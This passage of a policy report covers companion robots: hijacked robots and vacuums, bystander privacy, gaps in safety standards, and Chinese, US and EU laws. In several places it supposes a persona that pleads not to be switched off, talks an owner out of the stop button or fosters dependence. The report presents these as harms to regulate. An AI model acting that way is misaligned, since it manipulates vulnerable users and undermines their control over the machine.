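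How quickly a fault can be fixed depends partly on where it is. Bondu and Shark could fix theirs on their own servers, though no fix can recover conversations that someone has already copied. A fault in a robot's software remains until each robot gets an update, and many known faults may never be fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group behind the database judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety.

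### A stolen account with a body

Suppose an intruder gets into the companion account of a man who lives alone. If the companion is text-only, the intruder could read his messages and write to him as the character. If it is a walking robot, the intruder could also see whether he is home, speak to him in a voice he trusts and send the robot into another room. The intruder would learn from the companion's memories his late wife's name, his money worries and when he takes his sleeping pill. If the familiar voice asked him to let in a technician, he would have little reason to doubt it, and the intruder could watch whether he opened the door. He might also let the robot come closer than he would let a stranger's machine.

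Parts of this have already happened.

| What the intruder does | Researchers have shown it | Attackers have done it to owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads private conversations with a robot or AI toy | Bondu, Eiliko | No public case found |
| Rewrites a persona's memories and words | Eiliko | No public case found |
| Speaks through a moving robot and steers it | Ebo Air, Unitree G1 | Ecovacs vacuums |
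| Controls a device on someone's body | Qiui | Qiui |
| Combines a known persona's voice and memories with a body that can walk or grip | No public case found | No public case found |

In 2024, attackers hijacked an Ecovacs vacuum belonging to Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, and made it repeatedly shout racist obscenities, according to PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family*. Changing his password did not help, and the abuse stopped only when he switched the machine off. Attackers also used hijacked vacuums to chase pets. This behaviour was obviously abnormal, but an intruder who imitated a companion robot's usual manner might go unnoticed for weeks.

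The last row of the table is empty partly because so few homes have such a robot. The separate pieces exist, so it would be unwise to treat the empty row as evidence of good security. Fortune (2017) reported that the security firm IOActive had found flaws in UBTech's Alpha robots, and in Pepper and NAO, that could let someone use them to spy or cause harm. Those findings are nine years old, and the Alpha robots are much smaller than UBTech's U1.

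IOActive also remotely disabled safety features on industrial arms designed to work beside people. A companion robot's force and speed limits therefore need to be set in hardware that no network command can change. The maker could also require someone to press a button on the robot before a new phone or computer can move it or see through its cameras. A stolen password would then still expose the conversations, but it would not let an intruder move the robot or watch through its cameras from a new device.

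### People who never agreed

The robot records everyone in the room, not just the owner who accepted the terms. One participant in the Duke study said he would be comfortable with a robot but that his roommate might not be. Another wanted to keep house guests from accessing her robot. Guests might worry, in turn, that the persona could store what they say and bring it up later with the owner.

The owner's partner may sleep in the same room as the robot without ever having opened its app. The danger can also come from inside the household. Kingery warns that people might use a household AI to keep track of a partner or roommate, even if all its data stay in the home. For example, someone could ask the persona who visited that afternoon. A maker can have the persona refuse such questions and keep each person's conversations private from the others, including the owner.

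Parental controls protect, at best, the owner's children. One mother in the Duke study worried that a robot's camera would catch her daughter changing clothes. It could also catch a visiting friend, whose parents have no account and may not know that the robot is there.

A home carer is in a weaker position than a guest because she could lose her job for objecting to the robot. The robot may film her client while she washes him, and record a private phone call during her break. The client may be unable to consent to the filming, or may not remember consenting.

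1X promises to blur people who do not want to appear, but to blur only those people, the software has to tell them apart from everyone else, which could mean storing their faces. Blurring everyone who has not asked to be visible would avoid the need to store those faces.

Visitors also need controls that work without an account, such as a shutter over the camera and a switch that cuts power to the microphone. On a walking robot, closing the shutter should make the robot sit down and stay there, because it could walk into a visitor it cannot see.

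## Robot safety standards and what they leave out

A maker could adopt most of the safeguards suggested so far, such as a stop button that also silences the persona, but may skip them if no customer, law or standard requires them. A safety standard is a document in which experts agree on what a product must do and how to check that it does. Several standards apply to parts of a companion robot, but they were written for other machines.

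### How a safety standard works

A robot safety standard usually starts from a list of hazards, or possible sources of harm, such as a hot surface or a moving arm. The maker compares the list with its own product, adds any missing hazards and estimates each risk from how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The maker then reduces the risks that are too high and checks that the reductions worked.

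Robot safety standards take their method for reducing risk from ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The maker first tries to remove the hazard by changing the machine's design. If some risk remains, the maker adds protective measures, such as a sensor that stops the motors. Warnings and instructions come last, because people may not follow them.

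ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) requires battery charging contacts that nobody can accidentally touch while they are live. As a protective measure, the contacts should carry power only when the robot is connected, and the charger has to prevent overloading. The manual covers the remaining risks. The standard lists eight ways to check its requirements, including practical tests, measurements, examination of the software and a review of the risk assessment.

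In ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a maker can ignore every "should" and still conform. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A certificate shows that a robot met a standard's requirements, but not whether it is safe from hazards the standard leaves out.

### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482, published in February 2014, is the existing standard that best fits most companion robots. It applies to personal care robots, meaning non-medical service robots that directly improve people's quality of life. It names three types in particular: mobile servant robots, which move around and do tasks such as handling objects or exchanging information; physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, which support a person's own movements; and person carriers, which transport people.

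A walking companion could count as a mobile servant robot even if it does no housework, because conversation is a way of exchanging information. A humanoid that cannot walk fits none of the three types, but it could still meet the general definition of a personal care robot.

ISO 13482 excludes industrial robots, medical devices, military robots, flying and water-borne robots, anything faster than 20 km/h, and robot toys. The toy exclusion matters most for companion personas because children are among the people least able to judge a persona's advice. ISO 13482 calls for makers to consider a robot's wrong decisions, but a talking robot sold as a toy for a six-year-old falls under toy standards, which deal mainly with dangers such as choking, sharp edges, fire and toxic chemicals. A note in ISO 13482 suggests that its principles can be useful for excluded robots, so a toy maker could apply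 them anyway.

ISO 13482 also covers some hazards that can harm someone without the robot touching them. It has clauses on stress, incorrect autonomous decisions and people's lack of awareness of the robot. When assessing risks, the maker must pay particular attention to possible wrong decisions and to differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

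In principle, this includes the robot that moves a woman's walking frame out of her reach, since that is a wrong decision with a foreseeable result. But under the standard, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the robot's application and intended use, so two makers could accept different rates of the same mistake and both claim to have followed the method.

ISO's definition of "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits is also awkward for a companion robot. A hug can qualify even if the person being hugged has just said no. The definition makes sense for a robot that helps someone stand up, because the manufacturer has to decide which contacts are safe. For an affectionate persona, the standard would also need a rule about the user's permission and how the user can withdraw it.

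ISO 13482 acknowledges that in 2014 there were no comprehensive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for collisions with robots. The force limits used earlier in this report to calculate a safe walking speed come from a 2016 specification for industrial robots. ISO expected a future edition of ISO 13482 to include figures for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women.

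Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that the standard treats public places as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices, and that it lacks requirements to protect bystanders. They say it also neglects people's misbehaviour and social norms, including how close a robot may come to someone. Both also matter in a home, where visitors may meet a robot they did not choose or a teenager may provoke it for fun.

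### The unfinished revision

ISO has been preparing a second edition for years, and in August 2024 its members began voting on a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). The new title reflects the draft's wider scope, which includes service robots for both personal and professional use. The draft explicitly covers stationary robots as well as mobile and wearable ones, which would make clear that the standard applies to a humanoid that cannot walk.

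Other changes are less relevant to companions. The committee removed the clauses on robots that carry people, expanded those on wearable robots and added requirements for robots that use lifts. It also excluded cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards. Robot toys remain excluded.

The most useful addition for companion robots in the draft new edition is a clause on cybersecurity and data privacy, which includes control over who can access the robot. An intruder's ability to reach a robot's camera or motors would be a concern under this edition. The draft also has headings for mental stress and for physical contact between people and robots.

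The standard still has no annex devoted to pain or injury limits for children or frail people. Under a footnote, makers should instead consider whether another standard's figures for how fast people approach suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A new mandatory annex sets out how reliable the robot's safety functions must be, which should help with functions such as stopping and speed control.

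ISO had not published the revision by the summer of 2026. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and a European catalogue gave 22 March 2026 as the publication date. In June 2026, ISO's page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still showed a final draft in the approval phase. In its August bulletin, ISO (2026) did not list the draft among the votes opened or the standards published in July. A vote in the autumn was still possible, but unless ISO completed one quickly, the 2014 edition remains the current standard.

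Publication could give the document more force in Europe. Annexes in the draft link its requirements to European machinery law. If the European Union cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* (2024). Makers could still show compliance in another way.

ISO 12100, the general standard whose method ISO 13482 uses, is also being revised. A third draft was open for voting until 14 September 2026, so the committee may eventually have to adapt the new ISO 13482 to the revised version.

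### Which standard fits which product

A maker may need to apply several standards to one companion robot. The table lists the main product types, the closest standard for each, and the main doubt about each match.

| Product | Closest standard | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking toy for children | Toy standards, such as EN 71 in Europe and ASTM F963 in the United States | They say little about conversation, and ISO 13482 excludes robot toys |
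| Small mobile pet for adults | ISO 13482; UL 3300 in North America | The maker might sell it as a toy |
| App-controlled sex toy | ISO 3533 | A persona may control the movement |
| Sex doll with a moving face | ISO 3533 for the parts used in sexual contact | A few motors in the head may or may not make it a robot under ISO 13482 |
| Humanoid that cannot walk | ISO 13482; UL 3300 in North America | It is not one of the three types named in the 2014 edition |
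| Humanoid that walks | ISO 13482; UL 3300 in North America | The new standard for balancing robots is for industry only |

ISO 3533 (2021) sets requirements for the materials, design and user information of sex toys. These help with hygiene and irritation, but less with the hazards of a heavy motorised body. UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, is already in use and covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, a description that fits companion robots fairly well. Like ISO 13482, it is mainly a product safety standard, and a maker could meet it without showing that the persona is good for its user.

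A standard specifically for household robots is being drafted. In January, BSI, the British standards body, issued *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the British draft of IEC 63682. The standard comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical products. The title suggests that it would cover a robot in a living room, but does not establish whether the requirements extend to companionship or sexual use. The draft may also change before publication.

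ISO 25785-1 addresses the risk that a humanoid may fall when its power fails. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard has reached the committee draft stage, two stages before a final draft. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces that restrict or exclude the public. For household robots, it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

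ISO 13482, the standard that the maker of a walking companion robot would start with, has stability requirements. However, Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) points out that the standard was not designed for robots that walk on two legs. The article recommends an American technical report, TR R15.108, which explains how to analyse fall hazards in legged and other balancing robots. The report is optional guidance for industrial settings, which differ from a home, but a companion maker could still use its method.

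ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but they exclude service robots covered by ISO 13482, so they will not fill the gap either.

China has taken a broader approach. On 28 February 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national standard system for humanoids and other AI-controlled robots, developed with more than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users. Its six parts cover:

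- shared terms and five levels of robot intelligence
- AI models, computing and training data
- limbs and components
- complete machines
- safety and ethics
- applications, including elder care and household service

Robot Today calls this the first national standard system exclusively for such robots. The safety and ethics part includes privacy, rules for interacting with people, and a principle of giving humans priority. But a standard system is a framework for many documents, and a test laboratory needs the detailed requirements in each one. The principle of human priority, for example, does not specify how quickly a robot must let go of someone who pushes it away.

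The intelligence levels could also mislead buyers. The Chinese system grades the robot itself, so the grade is the same wherever the robot works. A companion robot could earn a high grade for understanding instructions and still be unsafe for an owner who cannot push its arm away.

### A walking humanoid with a romantic persona

Suppose a company sells adults a 40 kg humanoid that walks, has powered arms and speaks as a devoted romantic partner. Existing standards are most useful for its ordinary machine hazards. ISO 13482 sets requirements for charging, heat, electrical interference, collisions, stopping and force control. The maker would still need force limits that suit a frail owner.

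It is harder to say which standard covers walking. The robot is not industrial, so the maker would have to combine the stability requirements in ISO 13482 with methods for industrial humanoids. An assessor could reasonably ask how the robot falls when someone is sitting beside it, but there is no agreed test for this.

Whether sexual contact counts as an intended use depends partly on how the maker describes the robot. If the maker sells it for sex, the use is intended. If the maker insists that the robot is only for emotional companionship, as UBTech does with the U1, some owners may still try to use it for sex. A romantic persona makes such use easy to foresee, so a disclaimer should not excuse the maker from considering it. ISO 3533 can guide the choice of materials, but the maker would need other evidence to set force limits.

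It is also debatable whether a risk assessment under ISO 13482 covers the persona's decisions. Such an assessment clearly covers a robot that fetches the wrong medicine, because that is a wrong autonomous decision with a physical result. If the persona only tells its owner to take the wrong tablet, an assessor might treat this as the same hazard or as faulty information unrelated to the robot's movement. Mental stress could likewise include fear of a robot that approaches in the dark, but it is less clear that it would include grief after an update changes the persona.

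For several of the harms described earlier, none of the published product standards above seems to have a specific requirement:

- The persona begs its owner not to leave or switch it off.
- It discourages the owner from seeing friends.
- It carries a permission for a text hug over to a pair of motorised arms.
- The company ends the service and the character disappears.

ISO 13482 warns that its list of hazards is not complete, so a careful maker could add all four hazards to its own. But another maker could leave them out, and an assessor would find no clause that names them. The robot could then pass every physical test even if its persona talked an owner out of using the stop button.

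### Safety in the relationship

Jae-Seong Lee, who studies technology policy at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in Daejeon, South Korea, thinks this kind of gap has a deeper cause. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety cannot be a fixed property of the machine because it depends on both the robot and the person. The robot changes what the person does, which then changes what the robot senses and does next.

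Suppose a man with poor balance starts resting his hand on his companion robot's shoulder when he gets up. At first he barely needs it, but after six months he leans on it heavily because it has always been there. One morning the persona detects annoyance in his voice and moves the robot back to give him space, and he falls. The robot moved slowly and did not hit him. A test on the day he bought it would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from a habit that formed as he used it.

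Lee does not think makers can solve this by restricting where or with whom the robot operates. A factory can control the task, the space and who enters. Homes normally have older people, children, visitors, pets and clutter, so a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in a tidy room would be of little use as a household robot.

Lee also asks whose behaviour a standard should treat as normal. If engineers design a robot around how a healthy 30-year-old walks, it may misread someone who shuffles or has a tremor. He says older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet the groups that write the standard do not systematically include them. A committee has to choose some reference person, and he wants it to do so openly.

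Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its related guidance recognise unpredictability and wrong decisions as hazards, but he objects that no current standard turns this knowledge into enforceable rules for robots that act on their own in homes. In his view, the revision leaves the hardest questions to advice or future editions.

The 2024 draft includes a subsection on verification for autonomous decisions and actions, so Lee's claim is slightly too strong if it means that the revision has nothing on checking decisions. But in the 2014 edition, such subsections recommend types of check, such as a practical test or a software review, rather than a pass mark. Lee's main point stands, because a maker and an assessor could agree to test a robot's decisions and still disagree about how many bad ones it may make.

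### Why standards need limits

A test laboratory manager might reply that laboratories cannot certify a relationship. Two laboratories that test the same robot should reach the same result, so they need a set procedure and a number to compare with a limit. If safety depended on every owner's habits, a maker could never finish testing. If the standard only required "safe relationships", a maker could easily claim to comply, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

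Robot makers had no recognised limits for collisions with people until pain tests on volunteers provided some. Those limits are imperfect, but anyone with a force sensor can check whether a robot meets them. Relational harm, which comes through the user's bond with the persona, has no comparable measurements yet.

Experience with the robots is also limited. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000. These were sold for commercial and professional uses, so few would have produced evidence about living with a humanoid. The federation names safety standards among the problems still limiting their adoption.

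A standard can set measurable limits and still assess more than the machine. Industrial standards already do this in part. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 replaced the idea of a safe "collaborative robot" with that of a safe collaborative application, which includes the task, the workspace and the way people work. An assessor may therefore approve a robot for one job and reject it for another in the same building.

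In a factory, an engineer can reassess a robot when its task changes, but nobody does this at home. The man who gradually started leaning on his robot may not notice that he has changed how he uses it. A household standard could require the maker to look for such changes, for instance by having the robot detect that its owner regularly puts weight on it and arrange a new assessment.

Some parts of the relationship are also measurable now. A committee could limit how often a robot may approach someone again after a refusal, or require that it stop within a set time when people with different voices and abilities tell it to. It could also require that older and disabled people take part in the tests, which would answer some of Lee's concern about whose behaviour counts as normal. Dependence that develops over a year would be much harder to measure, so a requirement to monitor users and act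 on problems is more realistic than a single limit.

### Work on humanoid behaviour

The IEEE, an international engineering association, set up a study group to find out where humanoid robots need new standards. The group had more than 60 members, led by Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, and published its findings in September 2025. It recommended work on classification, stability and interaction between people and robots, Oitzman reports, but did not write a standard itself.

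A standards committee first has to classify robots so it can decide which machines a rule applies to. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather recommends classifying humanoids by what they can do, how they behave, where people use them and what risks they create, instead of by appearance. This would separate a walking U1 from a torso that cannot reach anyone. A companion's face would still matter because, as Prather points out, a human-like design makes people expect empathy and intuition.

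The group's work on stability would produce measures of how well a humanoid balances, tests of how it falls and rules for how it should react when it is about to fall. Prather calls falling the main safety concern with humanoids, but he also lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that current standards overlook. He says the main concerns in a warehouse are balance and lifting, while in elder care they are emotional trust, physical contact and ethics. A companion robot in a home raises the same concerns as one in elder care, but there are no care staff present.

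In September 2025, Prather expected the new standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies could not deploy humanoids in large numbers before 2027. UBTech launched the U1 in June 2026 without waiting for the standards.

Another working group, HRI4Humanoids, is trying to make social behaviour specific enough for a standard. Its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, asks experts for help with terms and technical specifications. It divides behaviour into seven categories: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing.

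These categories could help with "come and sit with me". A specification might state how close the robot may sit, how long it may look at someone, when it may touch their hand and how long it must wait after they pull away. Engineers can measure these with cameras, force sensors and a clock. Preferred distances vary by culture and person, so the group would probably have to specify both how a robot adjusts to its user and limits it may never exceed.

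The seven categories describe how a robot behaves socially, but not what it says. The category for sound includes tone of voice, volume and speaking rate, so it could cover a plea that is too loud or too close to someone's ear. A companion robot could meet every such limit and still tell its owner that it will be frightened if switched off.

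## Which laws reach a companion robot

A companion robot can fall under both laws about what chatbots say and laws about what machines do. In China, for example, it may have been illegal since July 2026 for a robot's persona to plead with its owner not to switch it off. Whether these laws apply to a robot depends on definitions that legislators mostly wrote with apps or factory machines in mind.

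### China's ban on inducing emotional dependence

China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026), the measures apply to services that use AI to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China and that simulate a natural person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication. They do not apply to customer service, work assistants, teaching tools and similar services that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

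The definition gives text, images, audio and video as examples of how the interaction may take place, so it easily covers a talking robot's conversation, though it does not mention robots. The December 2025 draft covered "products or services", but the final version covers only services. A persona that speaks through a U1 and its app is a service under either wording, but the change makes it less clear that the measures also govern the robot's arms. A robot pet that imitates an animal and never speaks probably falls outside the definition, because it does not simulate a person.

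*从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (张, 2026) argues that the test is whether the core service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship, not whether it has a voice or a character. On that reading, a humanoid sold for housework could fall outside the measures even if its owner confides in it every evening.

Several of the duties address problems that companion robots share with apps, but leave questions open once the persona has a body.

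| Duty | What it leaves open for a robot |
| --- | --- |
| Do not pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence or addiction, damaging their real relationships (Article 8) | Does following the owner to the door count? |
| Stop promptly when the user asks to leave by voice, keyword or on screen, and do not obstruct them by continuing the interaction (Article 19) | Must the body let go as well, and how fast? |
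| Remind the user after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18) | Is a robot that sits silently beside its owner in use? |
| Offer minors no virtual partners or relatives, and get a guardian's consent for other such services to under-14s (Article 14) | What should an adult's robot do when a child walks in? |
| Let users copy and delete past interaction data (Article 16) | Does this include room maps and a heartbeat felt during a hug? |
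| Announce in advance that the service will end, or promptly if that is impossible (Article 20) | What happens to a robot that needs the service to move safely? |

The ban on inducing dependence ties dependence to damage to the user's real relationships, which would be hard to show for someone who had few to begin with. Article 10 partly fills this gap by forbidding providers to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. But a regulator would then need evidence that the company had such a goal.

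The offending message may also be hard to find. 陈 (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, points out that messages can each comply with the rules and still add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators have to examine the product's design and aims. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, similarly argues in 人民日报海外版's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) that a provider that adds pop-up reminders and a minors' mode has not necessarily done its duty if the product still encourages people to keep talking.

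The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates enforcement, and the industry, police and market regulators also have enforcement powers. A provider of any size must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. An order to suspend the service is a more serious threat than a fine, because even the maximum fine is less than a quarter of the price of a U1 Ultra.

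Some companion apps changed quickly. 人民日报海外版 found that EVE and MoMood now required real-name checks, in which adults had to give an emergency contact's number, and that some platforms locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Huxiu's *“优必选们”急需打补丁* (2026) checked UBTech's public pages up to 13 July and found no explanation of a minors' mode or of how users could manage their data. Staff at the company's JD.com shop said its lifelike robot had no minors' mode and that they did not know whether users could delete past interactions. This does not prove a violation, because the check ended two days before the measures took effect and shop staff may not know what the engineers have built. UBTech sells the U1 only to adults, but the measures also require providers to identify minors who use a service anyway.

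Other Chinese rules may apply to the same robot. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect companion robots that strongly affect users' emotions to need an expert ethics review, unless another approval already covers ethics. They also describe draft rules on digital humans, open for comment until May 2026, that cover the use of a dead person's likeness and voice. Those rules could affect UBTech's planned copies of dead relatives if officials apply them to a robot's face as well as a face on a screen.

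段 and colleagues do not think a body necessarily makes emotional manipulation worse. A text companion leaves more to the user's imagination, and no physical awkwardness interrupts the fantasy. They see a robot's added risks mainly as physical injury and the constant presence of sensors in private rooms. They also consider it unsettled who is liable when a robot's own decision causes harm.

### American laws on companion chatbots

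California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition does not require a screen, so a robot could meet it.

The law exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, but only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces output likely to provoke an emotional response. A companion robot is meant to do both, so its maker could hardly rely on this exemption. Chatbots in video games are also exempt if they keep to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex.

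Anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and, at least every three hours, give a reminder to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A user injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

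New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, defines them more narrowly, as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A sociable robot that waits for its owner to raise every subject might not qualify. The U1, which UBTech says can start a conversation itself, is more likely to. The law has no exemption for devices.

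New York also requires a protocol for suicidal users and a notice telling every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. It can be spoken, which suits a robot without a screen. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These notices are meant to keep users from mistaking a machine for a person. With a household robot, users can also mistake a person for the machine when an operator takes control and speaks through it. Neither law specifically requires the company to tell users that a human has taken over, and New York's standard notice would be false during such a session.

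### Manipulation and disclosure under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which can influence "physical or virtual environments". The definition therefore covers a robot's movements as clearly as its words.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

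A persona that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half after they try to say goodbye would often fall short of this threshold, because it may have manipulated them without causing significant harm. Harm is much easier to establish if the persona talks a frail owner out of pressing the stop button while the robot's arm is squeezing their chest. The company does not have to intend the effect, but a regulator must still show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive.

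Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A maker could plausibly claim this exception for a plastic pet, but less plausibly for a robot with a silicone face, especially if the user has dementia. National authorities enforce the rule.

The act also classes emotion recognition from biometric data, such as a face or voice, as high-risk. This could include a robot that reads its owner's mood. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions themselves as high-risk, and that Italy's data protection authority has fined the company behind Replika €5 million. The fine shows that regulators can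 use privacy law against companions before the high-risk duties begin.

### Laws on the machine

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system powered by something other than direct human or animal effort. This definition clearly covers a humanoid robot with powered arms.

However, the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the exclusion would apply if a companion robot counts as a household appliance. The term suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a companion robot, so a maker would want an authority's opinion before relying on the exclusion.

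Where the regulation applies, makers must prevent dangerous contact and address psychological stress from interaction with the machine. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately in words, gestures and facial expressions and communicate what they plan to do. These requirements are more relevant to a companion persona than most machinery law is. An outside body must assess any safety function that depends on self-evolving machine learning, but a persona that only controls when the robot offers a hug would not trigger that assessment.

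The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software whose expected use includes a connection to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, makers will also have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. This should help owners if the maker loses interest in their robot, although the law cannot make a bankrupt company provide updates.

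The new EU Product Liability Directive governs compensation and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person need not prove negligence but must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A court can presume some of these if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

If the robot that bent over the woman at 3 a.m. because of a note from a chat app had broken her rib, its maker could not escape liability by blaming the persona company's software, since a maker is responsible for components it has integrated. The persona company could also be liable if its component was defective. The maker remains responsible for updates it controls and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If the maker is outside the EU, the woman can claim against the importer.

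The US Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles made or distributed for consumers to use at home, including companion robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve these products before sale. A company must report to the Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product either has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

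Compensation in the US depends mostly on state law. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida federal case over a Character.AI chatbot in which the judge refused to dismiss product liability claims about the app's design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the judge's reasoning.

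### When psychological harm counts

| Law | Who can act | Does psychological harm count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's interim measures | Regulators | Yes, the measures ban content that damages mental health |
| California SB 243 | Injured users | Probably; it requires an "injury in fact" and does not limit this to the body |
| New York's companion law | Attorney general | A penalty does not depend on showing harm |
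| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities | Yes, if it is significant |
| EU Machinery Regulation | National authorities | Makers must address psychological stress |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | National authorities | It concerns security and gives no right to compensation for distress |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured people | Yes, if doctors recognise it as damage to health |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Doubtful; it refers to personal injury and illness without naming mental harm |

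The liability directive distinguishes most clearly between types of harm. It covers diagnosed depression that an owner develops after an update changes their companion, but probably not a month of sadness. The owner with depression would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An update that removed a dangerous behaviour might have made the product safer.

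China's measures do not themselves give users compensation. A user could sue under the country's Civil Code, which allows damages for serious mental distress caused by an infringement of personal rights. It is uncertain whether a persona that fosters dependence infringes those rights.

### Chatbots in toys

Lawmakers have proposed tougher rules for children than for adults. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, introduced SB 867, a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots. He said the pause would give regulators time to develop safety rules. To become law, the bill had to pass both houses by the end of the session on 31 August and avoid a veto by the governor, who had until 30 September to act.

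A broader California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced the same month, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. Like any federal bill, it will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

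The EU has adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation that will require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health, but it does not apply until August 2030. The Cyber Resilience Act will apply to connected toys sooner, and it places those that talk or film in a category with stricter security checks.

A maker may avoid the toy rules by labeling a small talking robot a desk companion for adults, though regulators can look at how the product is designed and advertised. SB 243 still applies to children who use a general companion, but its special protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor.

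### The Chinese industry initiative and UBTech's response

On 4 July 2026, four days after the U1 launch, two industry bodies, the China Machinery Industry Federation and the Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100, issued an initiative on humanoid robots for emotional companionship, according to IT之家's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展，两协会联合倡议* (2026). The article also reports that industry and research organisations founded the committee in 2023 under the guidance of the industry ministry.

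The initiative calls on companies to build safety and ethics into design, development, advertising and use. It also calls for better privacy protection, quality control and prevention of physical injury (Yicai, *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展 两协会联合倡议*, 2026). The rest concerns technical progress and industrial cooperation. The published summary gives no limits, deadlines or penalties, and it does not mention emotional dependence, the main subject of the binding measures that took effect eleven days later.

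UBTech endorsed the initiative the same day and promised to apply it from research to sales. According to 澎湃新闻's *跌超10%，优必选回应仿生机器人伦理争议* (2026), the company had announced an ethics committee at the U1 launch and appointed Yan Jianguo, a legal expert and member of the national legislature, to lead its legal advisers. UBTech describes emotional companionship as a direction the state encourages. The measures do encourage companionship for older people, but they also forbid some ways a company might make it hard to give up.

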